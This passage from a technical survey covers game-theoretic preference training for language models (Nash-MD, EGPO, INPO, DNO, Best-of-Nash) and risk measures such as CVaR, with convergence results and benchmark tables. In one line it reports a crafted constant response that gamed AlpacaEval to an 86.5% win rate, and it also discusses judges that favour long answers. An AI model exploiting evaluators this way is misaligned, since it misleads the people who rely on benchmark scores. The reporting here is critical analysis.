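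The theory assumes that the developer can sample whole responses from the mixture, which is not feasible for a language model. In practice, the code mixes the two models' probabilities for the next token, samples that token, and repeats. This produces a different distribution over complete responses, so the convergence proof does not strictly apply.

### Moving the anchor

Mirror descent and Nash-MD are both designed to reach the regularised equilibrium, which a rival policy can still beat more than half the time. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) is designed to reach the unregularised Nash policy. Each update applies one KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy and another for moving away from an anchor policy, which Wang and colleagues call the magnet. The anchor starts as the reference policy. Once training has settled, the developer replaces the anchor with the resulting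 policy and repeats the process.

With the anchor fixed and a step size that is small relative to β, each update shrinks the policy's divergence from the regularised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ, so the last iterate converges at a geometric rate. Wang and colleagues also prove that each refresh of the anchor brings the regularised equilibrium strictly closer to a Nash policy and that the sequence of equilibria converges to one. They give no rate for this convergence, so a developer can't tell from the theory how many refreshes are needed.

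In the running example with β = 0.1 and a uniform starting anchor, the successive equilibria are:

| Anchor | A | B | C | Divergence from the Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 43% | 15% | 42% | 0.054 |
| First equilibrium | 38% | 9% | 52% | 0.027 |
| Second equilibrium | 31% | 9% | 60% | 0.014 |

The divergence roughly halves with each refresh, but refreshing the anchor gives up some of the KL penalty's protection. The penalty limits changes in the odds between two responses to a factor of exp(1/β) relative to the current anchor. After n rounds, the limit relative to the original reference is exp(n/β), which soon becomes too loose to be meaningful. If developers rely on the penalty to keep the model near a policy they know to be safe, they have to decide how far the anchor may move from that policy.

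### Looking ahead before stepping

EGPO keeps the anchor fixed and changes how the algorithm takes the step. Each update has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary mirror-descent step from the current policy to get a trial policy.
2. Return to the current policy and take the step again, this time using win rates against the trial policy.

In the running example with η = 5 and no penalty, the trial policy after the first part is the one that overshot earlier, with 51% on A, 22% on B and 26% on C. Against this policy, A wins 56% of comparisons, B 35% and C 51%. C's win rate has risen because A is now more common. Stepping from the uniform policy with these win rates gives A 48%, B 16% and C 36%. A still overshoots, but C is now moving towards its equilibrium share of 57%.

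Further updates spiral inwards. After 10 updates the policy gives A 27%, B 22% and C 51%, and after 20 it gives them 28%, 16% and 55%. By then the best rival wins 51% of comparisons against it, compared with 58% against the plain update's policy. Look-ahead needs two sets of win rates per update, so it is fairer to compare 10 look-ahead updates with 20 plain ones. Look-ahead still does better, with the best rival winning 54% of comparisons, and it keeps improving while the plain update cycles.

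For the regularised game, Zhou and colleagues prove that the divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T updates is at most

(1 − ηβ)^T × (initial divergence) + 4σ² log(3|Y|)/β,

where |Y| is the number of possible responses and σ² measures the noise in the estimated win rates. Noise therefore sets a floor but doesn't slow the approach to it. With exact win rates and a uniform reference policy, EGPO can also get within ε of equilibrium in the unregularised game, as measured by the duality gap. The number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε, and β has to shrink in proportion to ε.

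The main weakness of this result is that the proof requires a step size η of at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1). For three responses that limit is about 1/7, far below the 5 used in the example, where look-ahead works anyway. For a language model, |Y| is the number of possible texts, so the theorem covers only steps too small to be useful. The theorem also gives every response its own score, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. The theorem explains why look-ahead should help, but only experiments can show whether it does in a large model.

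EGPO does have one advantage that doesn't depend on the step size. Many other methods define each new policy as the minimiser of a loss, which a developer can only approximate with a limited number of gradient steps. The errors can build up from one round to the next, and most convergence proofs ignore them. EGPO's update consists of two gradient steps, so it has no inner minimisation to approximate. Even so, Zhou and colleagues had to approximate uniform sampling by drawing responses from the current model at a high temperature and restricting each token to the ten most likely choices.

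### Turning the update into a loss on sampled responses

Another group of methods carries out the plain update with sampled text. Swamy and colleagues' SPO, from 2024, uses reinforcement learning. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, each response receives its win rate against the others as a reward, and a standard algorithm such as PPO trains the policy on these rewards. SPO trains only one model because the two players in the game are symmetric.

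SPPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed the same year, replaces reinforcement learning with regression. Without a penalty, the plain update changes the log-probability of a response by η times its win rate, minus a normalising constant. SPPO approximates that constant by η/2 and minimises

(log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])²,

where π_t is the current policy. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should gain 0.1η in log-probability, and one that wins half of them should stay where it is.

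Rosset and colleagues' DNO, also from 2024, uses classification. It applies the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model to the difference between two responses' win rates, which gives a target probability. It then trains the policy with a cross-entropy loss so that the policy's change in log-odds implies the same probability. The loss resembles DPO's, but the "reward" is the win rate against the current policy, so it changes from round to round.

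Both SPPO and DNO need a win rate for each response, and estimating one takes many comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this with a method called INPO. In each round, the current policy π_t generates pairs of responses, a judge picks the winner y_w and the loser y_l of each pair, and the next policy minimises the average of

(log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − ηβ log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] − (1 − ηβ) log[π_t(y_w)/π_t(y_l)] − η/2)².

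The first term is the new policy's log-odds of the winner over the loser. The next two terms subtract a weighted average of the reference and current policies' log-odds, which keeps the new policy near both. The target η/2 replaces η times the difference in win rates. One label is a crude estimate of that difference, but both responses come from π_t, so each serves as a random opponent for the other. The errors average out over many pairs, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has the same minimiser as one that uses the true win rates. If ηβ = 1, the current policy drops out of the formula and INPO's loss becomes the ordinary IPO loss on fresh data.

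These methods have different known convergence guarantees. Zhou and colleagues list only average-iterate guarantees for SPO and SPPO, with the number of updates growing as 1/ε². INPO's average policy has the same kind of guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues also prove that its last iterate converges at a rate of 1/T when the step size shrinks over time.

The last-iterate proof assumes that log(π_t/π_ref) stays bounded during training, and Zhou and colleagues objected that no one had verified this. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) have since proved a bound of 2/β in *Beyond Pessimism*, for exact updates with step sizes up to 1/β. The bound holds because, apart from a normalising constant, each update replaces the log-ratio with a weighted average of its old value and the win rate divided by β, and win rates can't exceed 1.

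Typical training runs are far too short for such a rate to give a useful limit. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran INPO for three rounds with β = 0.0025. For those values, the theorem's upper limit on the divergence is more than one million.

Their experiments suggest that overshooting also occurs in real models. When they trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and increased INPO's step size eightfold, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark fell from 54% to 30%, below the starting model's 35%. They also reduced β to a quarter of its original value, so the step size may not be the only cause. A reward model supplied the training feedback, so the preferences contained no cycles. This rules out the cycling in the three-response example and makes overly large steps the more likely explanation.

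### What an update costs

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, but most game-based methods need new text at every round because the opponent changes. For large models, generating that text can take longer than the gradient steps, and look-ahead adds a second batch per update.

Judging the text also takes compute. A reward model needs eight evaluations to score eight responses, whereas a preference model needs 28 to compare them all with one another. INPO needs only one judgement per pair, which is much of its practical appeal, but each judgement carries little information.

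In the running example, A's win rate against a uniform opponent is 0.167 higher than B's. If the training code estimates that difference by comparing both with one random opponent response, the result is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.70. Averaging about 70 such estimates brings the standard error down to half the difference. Dividing by β = 0.1 multiplies both the difference and its noise by ten, so a small β calls for smaller steps or larger batches. A preference model that outputs probabilities removes part of this noise but adds its own systematic errors.

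Calandriello and colleagues note that Online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, whereas the standard implementation of Nash-MD adjusts only one and uses the other as the opponent. Updating both makes fuller use of each judgement and can reduce the variance of the gradient.

### Responses the model never tries

Sampling more pairs doesn't help if the policy never produces the responses that matter. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can have this problem. They construct a game in which its duality gap stays above a constant until the number of sampled pairs becomes exponential in 1/β. With β = 0.01, their bound implies that INPO fails in this game with at least 95% probability, even with about 900 million sampled pairs.

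The exponential comes from the same limit of exp(1/β). When the penalty is weak, a response that the reference policy almost never gives can still be common at equilibrium. A method that samples only from its own policy has to produce that response by chance before it can learn that it is good. The game is a worst case, and at β = 0.1 the bound is too weak to rule anything out. But Nan and colleagues use values of β well below 0.01 in their experiments, and the theory does not guarantee that ordinary sampling is enough there.

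Their remedy, ENPO, adds two components to the INPO-style update:

- A term that rewards the new policy for assigning high probability to its predecessor's recent responses, which keeps consecutive policies close together.
- A second policy, the explorer, which generates responses on which the data so far leave the most room for disagreement about the current policy.

The explorer matters more in a game than in reward maximisation, which only requires finding good responses. A method that seeks an equilibrium also has to find the opponents that would beat its current policy, and these may produce text that the policy never would.

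With these additions, the number of samples no longer grows exponentially in 1/β. The result is still far from practical, because the batch size in round t grows as t³ and finding the explorer is a hard optimisation problem. Nan and colleagues describe a second algorithm, BENPO, whose total duality gap over T rounds grows only as log T, but it has to solve a full game at every round. For the experiments they used DENPO, a version that replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute. DENPO performed better than the untrained model at the step size where INPO performed worse. But the theorem does not cover the approximation, and DENPO's gains may come as much from the stabilising term as from exploration.

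### Learning from a fixed dataset

A developer who can't collect new comparisons cannot explore. The usual precaution is pessimism, assigning low values to responses that the data barely cover. Zhang, Chen and Jiang show that the KL penalty can make pessimism unnecessary. Their method fits a preference model to n recorded comparisons by least squares, then finds the regularised equilibrium of the fitted game. The duality gap shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for earlier pessimistic methods.

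The proof has three steps:

1. An error of size e in the fitted payoffs moves the equilibrium by at most 2e/β. Only errors in comparisons that involve the true equilibrium policy count, because the symmetry of the game cancels the rest.
2. The duality gap grows with the square of the distance from the equilibrium and the square of the payoff error, so small errors do little damage.
3. The squared error of a least-squares fit shrinks as 1/n.

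Self-play on the fitted preference model can replace the exact solution. After T updates with a shrinking step size, the final policy has the same guarantee plus an error proportional to 1/(β√T). This version needs no new human judgements, because the preference model supplies all the win rates. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to games with several steps.

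The bound that gives the 1/n rate also contains a factor of 1/β³, which is 1,000 for β = 0.1 and one million for β = 0.01, so a weak penalty requires a correspondingly large dataset. The data must also cover comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every response that a rival might give. Earlier work on zero-sum games showed that no method can do without this kind of coverage in the worst case. Developers don't know the equilibrium in advance, so they can't check whether their dataset meets the condition. If the people who collected the data avoided dangerous prompts or never sampled certain answers, the fitted game can be badly wrong for those prompts and answers, and self-play will then optimise against the error.

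## Do game-theoretic methods beat reward-based training?

Game-theoretic methods usually improve on the model they start from, and they often score higher than offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons. But they tend to use newly generated responses, a strong judge and several rounds of training, any of which could produce the gain on its own.

### An independent test of Direct Nash Optimization

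In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes for Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). They ran the experiments in 2024 on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

The practical version of DNO is simpler than the theoretical one. Each of its three rounds has four steps:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o, acting as teacher, supplies a sixth.
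2. GPT-4o scores all six from 0 to 6 against a rubric.
3. The code pairs each response that scores at least 5 with any that score at least two points lower. If the model's own response beats the teacher's, a one-point gap is enough.
4. The model trains on these pairs, plus some from earlier rounds, with the DPO loss. The policy from the start of the round serves as the reference.

Each response receives a single score, so the preference pairs for a prompt can't form a cycle. The experiment therefore tests DNO's training procedure, but not its ability to handle preferences that a single score can't express.

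The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with rated responses. For testing, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with an opponent's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which are regression estimates of how often a model would win if the two answers were equally long.

| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
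|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| With offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% | 2,173 |
| With DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| With DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.4% | 55.2% | 1,873 |

DNO's final win rate against GPT-4o is 8.3 points higher than offline DPO's, but its lead is only 3.8 points against GPT-4-0613, an older OpenAI model. DPO also had weaker data, because it learned from UltraFeedback's stored responses, written by 2023 models, while DNO had new responses from GPT-4o. For Mistral, DNO raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 6.8% to 18.4%, while offline DPO reached 7.1%.

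The teacher's responses mattered a great deal. In a separate set of runs on Llama, the full procedure scored 43.9% against GPT-4o, and removing the teacher's responses cut this to 37.0%. What remains without them is essentially online DPO with several candidates per prompt, and its score matched that of offline DPO, although the two runs used different data and amounts of training. Other changes to the choice of pairs had similar effects:

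- Always treating the teacher's response as the winner gave 35.2%.
- Keeping only the pairs that the teacher's response won gave 38.0%.
- Dropping the pairs from earlier rounds gave 35.0%, compared with 44.9% for a matched run that kept them.

The number of fresh responses per prompt made little difference. With one, three, five or seven responses, the win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%. Raising the minimum score gap from one point to five changed the win rate by at most 2.4 percentage points.

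These comparisons are less reliable than they look because Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. The runs that varied the score gap used separate code and a cap on training steps. With the standard two-point gap, they reached 37.7%, about 6 points below the full procedure elsewhere in the study, a difference as large as several of the ablation effects. Switching between two learning rates also changed win rates against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points.

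The measured effect of the teacher's responses also depends on the length adjustment. Without it, removing those responses lowered the win rate against GPT-4o only from 41.8% to 40.9%, and slightly raised the win rate against GPT-4-0613. The full procedure produced the longest answers in this set of runs, averaging 5,324 characters, and no one has checked whether the adjustment works for answers that long.

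A strong judge accounts for part of the gain. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the scorer, the 8B model gained 8.4 points against GPT-4o instead of 13.6. For Mistral, scoring with a larger model from the same family kept 82% of the gain. A proprietary model is therefore helpful but not essential for scoring. This conclusion may not extend to the teacher's responses, because Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote them in these runs.

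### Comparison with online DPO

The most informative test of the game itself would compare a Nash method with online DPO, using the same prompts, fresh responses, judge and tuning effort. Tsai and colleagues ran online DPO and SPPO, but they did little tuning and both methods ended slightly below the starting model, so they draw no conclusions about either.

Nan and colleagues come closer. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, they compared INPO and their own DENPO with XPO, a version of online DPO that assumes the Bradley–Terry model and adds a term to encourage exploration. Every method used 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each of three rounds, and the table shows averages over three training runs per method. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

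| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% | – |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% | 960,000 |
| INPO | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 480,000 |
| DENPO, best setting | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% | 480,000 |

INPO beat XPO by 5 to 7 points on these benchmarks with half as many generated responses. General preferences cannot explain this lead, because the training feedback came from a reward model, whose scores cannot produce cyclic preferences. The loss may explain it, since INPO's has a fixed target and DPO's does not. The source of the responses may also matter, since INPO drew all of them from the current policy, whereas XPO drew half from the reference policy. The tuning also differed, with results for four settings each of INPO and DENPO but only one of XPO.

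DENPO's advantage over INPO depends on the step size. At the default setting, DENPO scored slightly lower than INPO on both AlpacaEval measures and about the same on Arena-Hard. It beat INPO only at larger step sizes, where INPO's scores fell. Nan and colleagues present this as evidence that DENPO is more stable, which seems right, but they picked the best setting using the same benchmarks they report.

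More training rounds don't necessarily help. To match DENPO's computing time, Nan and colleagues extended one INPO run from three rounds to six. Its AlpacaEval score, judged by GPT-4o-mini, ended at 45.6%, down from 54.0% at an earlier checkpoint. Its Arena-Hard score ended at 33.8%, below the starting model's. After a similar number of GPU-hours, DENPO scored 57.9% on AlpacaEval and 54.0% on Arena-Hard. In the DNO experiment, the Llama model improved in every round, but more than half of its final gain against GPT-4o came from the first.

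### Seeking an equilibrium without retraining

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and play the game each time a user asks a question. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) propose a method called Best-of-Nash:

1. The model writes N responses to the prompt.
2. A preference model compares every pair of them.
3. A linear program finds the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of the N responses.
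4. The system draws its answer from the equilibrium probabilities.

A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated self-play updates on the same table of comparisons and averages the resulting policies. It saves time after the comparisons are complete, but it needs just as many comparisons.

The method's main drawback is the number of comparisons it needs. With N = 64, the preference model has to compare 2,016 pairs of responses for a single prompt, whereas ordinary best-of-N sampling needs only 64 reward-model scores. These comparisons must be repeated for every new prompt, so retraining may well take less computation overall for a widely used model. However, the method works with models whose parameters the developer can't access.

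Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a draw. Draws count as half a win in the table, which also includes results for a simpler rule that picks the response with the highest Borda score.

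| Dataset | Single response | Borda | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing among 64 responses. Best-of-Nash leads Borda by 1 to 3 points, but with 100 prompts the standard error of each figure can be as high as 5 points. In 73.8% of the samples checked, the Borda winner beat every other response, so both rules pick it.

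On the TL;DR prompts, Best-of-Nash also roughly matched a DPO-trained version of the same model. The comparison gave Best-of-Nash an advantage, because the DPO model was trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, not TL;DR.

Hosseini and colleagues also compared their methods with Nash-MD fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, using the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Nash-MD raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0% with the same preference model. However, the fine-tuned model was trained for only one pass through the data, and it generates one response instead of choosing from 64.

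The theoretical guarantee is of little use for language models. It bounds the duality gap by 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on a pair of responses and C is one divided by the probability of the least likely response. With four equally likely responses and an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.6, which allows a rival to win up to 80% of the time. For a language model, C is so large that the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible gap, and so guarantees nothing. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

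### Do general preference models help?

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, address this question more directly by keeping the training algorithm, SPPO, and changing the preference model. They compared a Bradley–Terry model with two alternatives:

- A general preference model gives each response a list of numbers and computes the preference from both lists, which allows cycles.
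- Their hybrid adds a score to the general model.

With preference models built on Gemma 2B, SPPO scored 40.9% on Arena-Hard using Bradley–Terry and 42.1% using the general model. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the 1.2-point difference is well within sampling error. The hybrid reached 46.8%, but only with a modified version of SPPO that gives more weight to the score in early rounds and to the cyclic part later.

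Huang and colleagues also trained a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.4% to 48.8% with SPPO on a Bradley–Terry reward model, and to 52.2% with the hybrid and the modified algorithm. Self-play on an ordinary reward model produced about three quarters of the total gain. The rest may come from general preferences, the new schedule or both.

To test Best-of-Nash, Hosseini and colleagues trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same HelpSteer2 data, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model. They used each to choose among 128 responses. Selecting with the reward model raised the win rate from 47% to 64%, and selecting with the preference model and an equilibrium raised it to 68%. If this test also used 100 prompts, the 4-point gap is suggestive at best.

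### How often do preferences form cycles?

The case for general preferences depends on preferences that form cycles (A over B, B over C, and C over A), but most of the data in these experiments could not contain any. UltraFeedback stores ratings for each response, so pairs based on the average rating cannot form a cycle. Huang and colleagues had to construct cycles from UltraFeedback to test their model, by judging each of three comparisons on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

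Large collections of human preferences can have the same limitation. *LFQA-HP-1M*, by Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers. One of its main sources derives preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, on the assumption that people prefer a later comment to an earlier one if the later one has a higher score. Preferences derived this way can't form a cycle within a discussion, even if the voters' actual preferences did.

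Jahan and colleagues measured how often AI judges' preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They could test only cases where the first two verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so a judge that answered at random would complete a cycle half the time. GPT-4o completed a cycle in 4.7% of these cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. If the order of the answers is arbitrary, these rates correspond to about 2%, 4% and 6% of all sets of three answers.

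Judge error probably explains many of these cycles. Gemini 2.5 produced about three times as many as GPT-4o but agreed with human choices about as often (68% versus 69% of the time). If the extra cycles reflected real human preferences, we might expect Gemini to agree with people more often. The literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also concludes that AI judges commonly produce cycles and that weaker judges produce more of them.

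*ELSPR* (2025) describes two situations in which AI judges tend to produce cycles. In the first, the responses are too similar in quality for the judge to tell apart reliably. These cycles do little harm, since any of the responses would serve about equally well. In the second, the responses have different strengths, so each one beats another on most of the qualities that matter. These cycles can reflect a real conflict between values, and they are the kind where a Nash policy would be useful.

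If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, a simple count of inconsistent judgements treats a 49% preference for A over C, which is almost a tie, the same as a 0% preference, which is a clear contradiction. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out this problem and proposes a measure of how far the judgements depart from consistency.

Even a clear cycle matters only if it affects the choice of the best response. In the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, at most 26.2% could have lacked a response that beat all the others. That figure describes a learned preference model and may partly reflect the model's errors. None of these studies measures how often the pooled preferences of human annotators form cycles. Liu and colleagues' theorem about large sets of responses cannot replace such a measurement, because it assumes a particular random model of annotators.

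### Length and the choice of judge

AI judges can favour long answers, so a model can win more often by writing more. In tests by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice. DNO made the Llama model's answers about 70% longer, and Mistral's grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. The scoring step had no explicit control for length. Length is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the length-controlled win rates also rose, but that adjustment is a statistical estimate. Comparing answers of equal length would be more convincing.

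Using the same judge for training and testing creates a separate problem. In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's responses, scored the candidates, judged the benchmark and was one of the two opponents, so the trained model may simply have learned to write more like GPT-4o. Li and colleagues, cited by Tsai and colleagues, measured how strongly judges favour models that learned from their output. The average effect was about 24% when the judge and the source of the data were the same model, and 3–9% when they belonged to the same family. Those figures come from other settings, so they can't simply be subtracted from DNO's results.

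The gain was smaller with Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, which fits this explanation but also the simpler one that GPT-4o is the better scorer. Using the older GPT-4-0613 as the opponent doesn't show which explanation is right, because GPT-4o still judged the answers. Tsai and colleagues did not test their models with human judges.

The other experiments separate training from testing more clearly. Nan and colleagues trained on an open-weight reward model and tested with two OpenAI judges. Both judges ranked the methods in the same order, but DENPO's lead over INPO was 4.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo. Hosseini and colleagues also used different models for selection and testing. A separate judge reduces the risk of rewarding imitation but doesn't remove biases that judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

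AlpacaEval is also easy to exploit. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues, who showed that a model that always returned the same specially crafted text achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A high score shows only that a particular judge prefers a model's answers, though this result doesn't mean that the Nash-trained models exploit the benchmark.

### Earlier results and use by large laboratories

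The first results were encouraging. Munos and colleagues reported in 2023 that Nash-MD did well against reward-based training on the TL;DR summarisation task. In 2024 Rosset and colleagues used DNO to bring a 7-billion-parameter model to a 33% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo was also the teacher and scorer. INPO reached 42.6% on the same benchmark that year with a Llama 3 8B model, using an open-weight preference model as the judge.

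Later work confirms that these methods can produce large gains, but weakens the case that the game-theoretic formulation causes them. SimPO, a reward-based method that trains on a fixed dataset, reached 44.7% on the same benchmark in 2024, although it started from a different version of Llama 3 8B. Using SPPO, Huang and colleagues obtained large gains even with a Bradley–Terry model, while the lightly tuned run by Tsai and colleagues produced none.

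Tsai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Tang and colleagues attribute the advantage of online over offline training mainly to sampling from the current policy. Such sampling would benefit both Nash methods and online DPO.

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed Nash-MD, and researchers at Microsoft developed DNO, but no large AI laboratory appears to have disclosed using Nash-style training for a released model. This is only weak evidence that they don't use it, because the laboratories publish few details of their preference training.

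## How can training take account of bad outcomes as well as averages?

The average win rates in the previous section can hide rare failures. Risk measures replace the average with a summary that gives bad outcomes more weight.

### Two risk measures

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, R and S, and four opponents are equally likely. R beats three of them with probability 0.75 but the fourth with probability 0.15. S beats each of them with probability 0.55. R has the higher average, 0.60 compared with 0.55.

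Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.25, only the fourth opponent counts, so R scores 0.15 and S scores 0.55. At α = 0.5, R scores 0.45. The two responses tie at α = 0.75, and S scores higher at every smaller α.

Entropic risk at level τ uses all the outcomes but averages them on an exponential scale:

−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τZ)],

where Z is the payoff. Low payoffs make exp(−τZ) large, so they dominate as τ grows. When τ is close to zero the formula gives the ordinary average, and when τ is very large it gives the worst outcome. S always scores 0.55 because its payoff never varies. R scores 0.563 at τ = 1, still ahead, and 0.288 at τ = 10. The tie comes at about τ = 1.3.

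To see the effect on a trained policy, put these values in place of the reward in the KL-regularised solution, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives R and S equal probability:

| Measure | Value of R | Value of S | R's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.55 | 62% |
| Entropic risk, τ = 1 | 0.563 | 0.55 | 53% |
| Entropic risk, τ = 10 | 0.288 | 0.55 | 7% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.55 | 2% |

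These figures hold the opponents fixed, whereas in a game the opponents would change too.

The level α is a unitless fraction, but τ multiplies the payoff, so a value of τ that suits win rates may be far too large or too small for a reward model's scores. Strong risk aversion also leaves little reason to improve a response where it already does well. If R's win rate against the first three opponents rose from 0.75 to 1, its CVaR would stay at 0.15 and its entropic risk at τ = 10 would rise only from 0.288 to 0.289.

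### Risk as a worst-case reweighting

Both measures have a second definition, in which an adversary changes the probabilities of the outcomes before anyone takes the average. Let P be the original distribution and Q the adversary's. CVaR is

CVaR_α(Z) = min E_Q[Z],

where Q may give each outcome at most 1/α times its original probability. The adversary's best plan is to raise the worst outcomes to this limit until the probability runs out, which leaves exactly the worst fraction α. With α = 0.25 the limit is a factor of four, so the adversary can make the fourth opponent certain.

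For entropic risk, the adversary may choose any Q but pays for moving away from P:

−(1/τ) log E_P[exp(−τZ)] = min { E_Q[Z] + (1/τ) KL(Q ‖ P) }.

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution has the same form, with Q proportional to P exp(−τZ). At τ = 10, the adversary raises the probability of R's worst opponent from 25% to 99%. R's average payoff falls to about 0.15, and the KL penalty adds about 0.13, giving the 0.29 in the table. At τ = 1, the penalty's weight is ten times as high, and the adversary raises that probability only to 38%. Entropic risk is therefore an average under the worst reweighting plus a penalty, while CVaR is the average under the worst permitted reweighting, with no penalty added.

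These are two cases of a general result. In 2002, Föllmer and Schied, working in mathematical finance, studied measures with three properties. A payoff that is never worse than another gets at least as high a value, adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its value, and the value of a mixture of two payoffs is at least the same mixture of their values. Under mild technical conditions, every such measure is the lowest value, over reweightings of the outcomes, of the average payoff plus a penalty that depends on the reweighting.

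The second definition helps developers choose the level α. If they think some kind of opponent or request could be up to four times as common in use as in the training data, they have a reason to choose α = 0.25. But reweighting can't raise a probability of zero, so neither measure protects against a kind of failure that never appears in the data.

### What varies, and what counts as bad

A reasonable objection to this work is that its methods use "risk" to mean quite different things. Suppose model A always fails on 10% of prompts and always succeeds on the rest, while model B fails 10% of the time on every prompt. Both succeed 90% of the time. If we average over each prompt's responses and then take CVaR over prompts at α = 0.1, A scores 0 and B scores 0.9. If we instead take CVaR over each prompt's responses and then average over prompts, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0, so the ranking reverses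 even though the measure, level and data are the same.

Developers can apply risk in at least five places, each of which guards against a different failure:

- **Prompts:** the model handles a rare kind of request badly every time.
- **Sampled responses:** the model usually answers a request well but occasionally gives a bad answer.
- **Annotators:** an answer pleases most people but not a particular group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains for the worst-off group, has a similar aim.
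- **Opponents:** a response beats most rivals but loses badly to one, as R does.
- **Successive tokens:** the model departs sharply from the reference policy at some point in the text, and an average over possible next tokens hides it.

Horwitz and colleagues show that only some of these choices change the training target. In their risk-adjusted version of the IPO loss, adjusting for risk over annotators or opponents changes the win rates and therefore the equilibrium, while adjusting for risk over prompts or pairs of sampled responses only reweights the squared errors. A policy that meets every target has no errors to reweight, so the target for each prompt stays the same. The reweighting can still matter in practice, because a real model can't meet every target and the weights influence where its errors remain.

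Methods that adjust for risk in the same place can still control different quantities, such as a win rate, a reward, a harm score or a change in probabilities. A good result for one method is therefore not evidence for the others, even though they share the mathematics of reweighting.

### Drift from the reference policy

Financial mathematicians developed CVaR, and in 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to optimise it. Reinforcement learning researchers were using it by 2015. Chaudhary and colleagues brought it to language model fine-tuning in 2024 with RA-RLHF, which applies CVaR to complete responses to reduce toxic text.

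Ra-DPO, introduced in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), instead uses a nested risk measure, which adjusts for risk again at every token. The adversary in the second definition of CVaR can then multiply a token's probability by up to 1/α at each step. With α = 0.1, CVaR over complete responses considers the worst 10% of them, but two nested steps can concentrate on the worst 1%. Over a long response, the measure comes close to considering only the worst case. Nesting keeps the optimisation tractable because the value of the next token depends only on the text so far.

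The resulting loss is

−log σ(u − δ), with δ = β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)].

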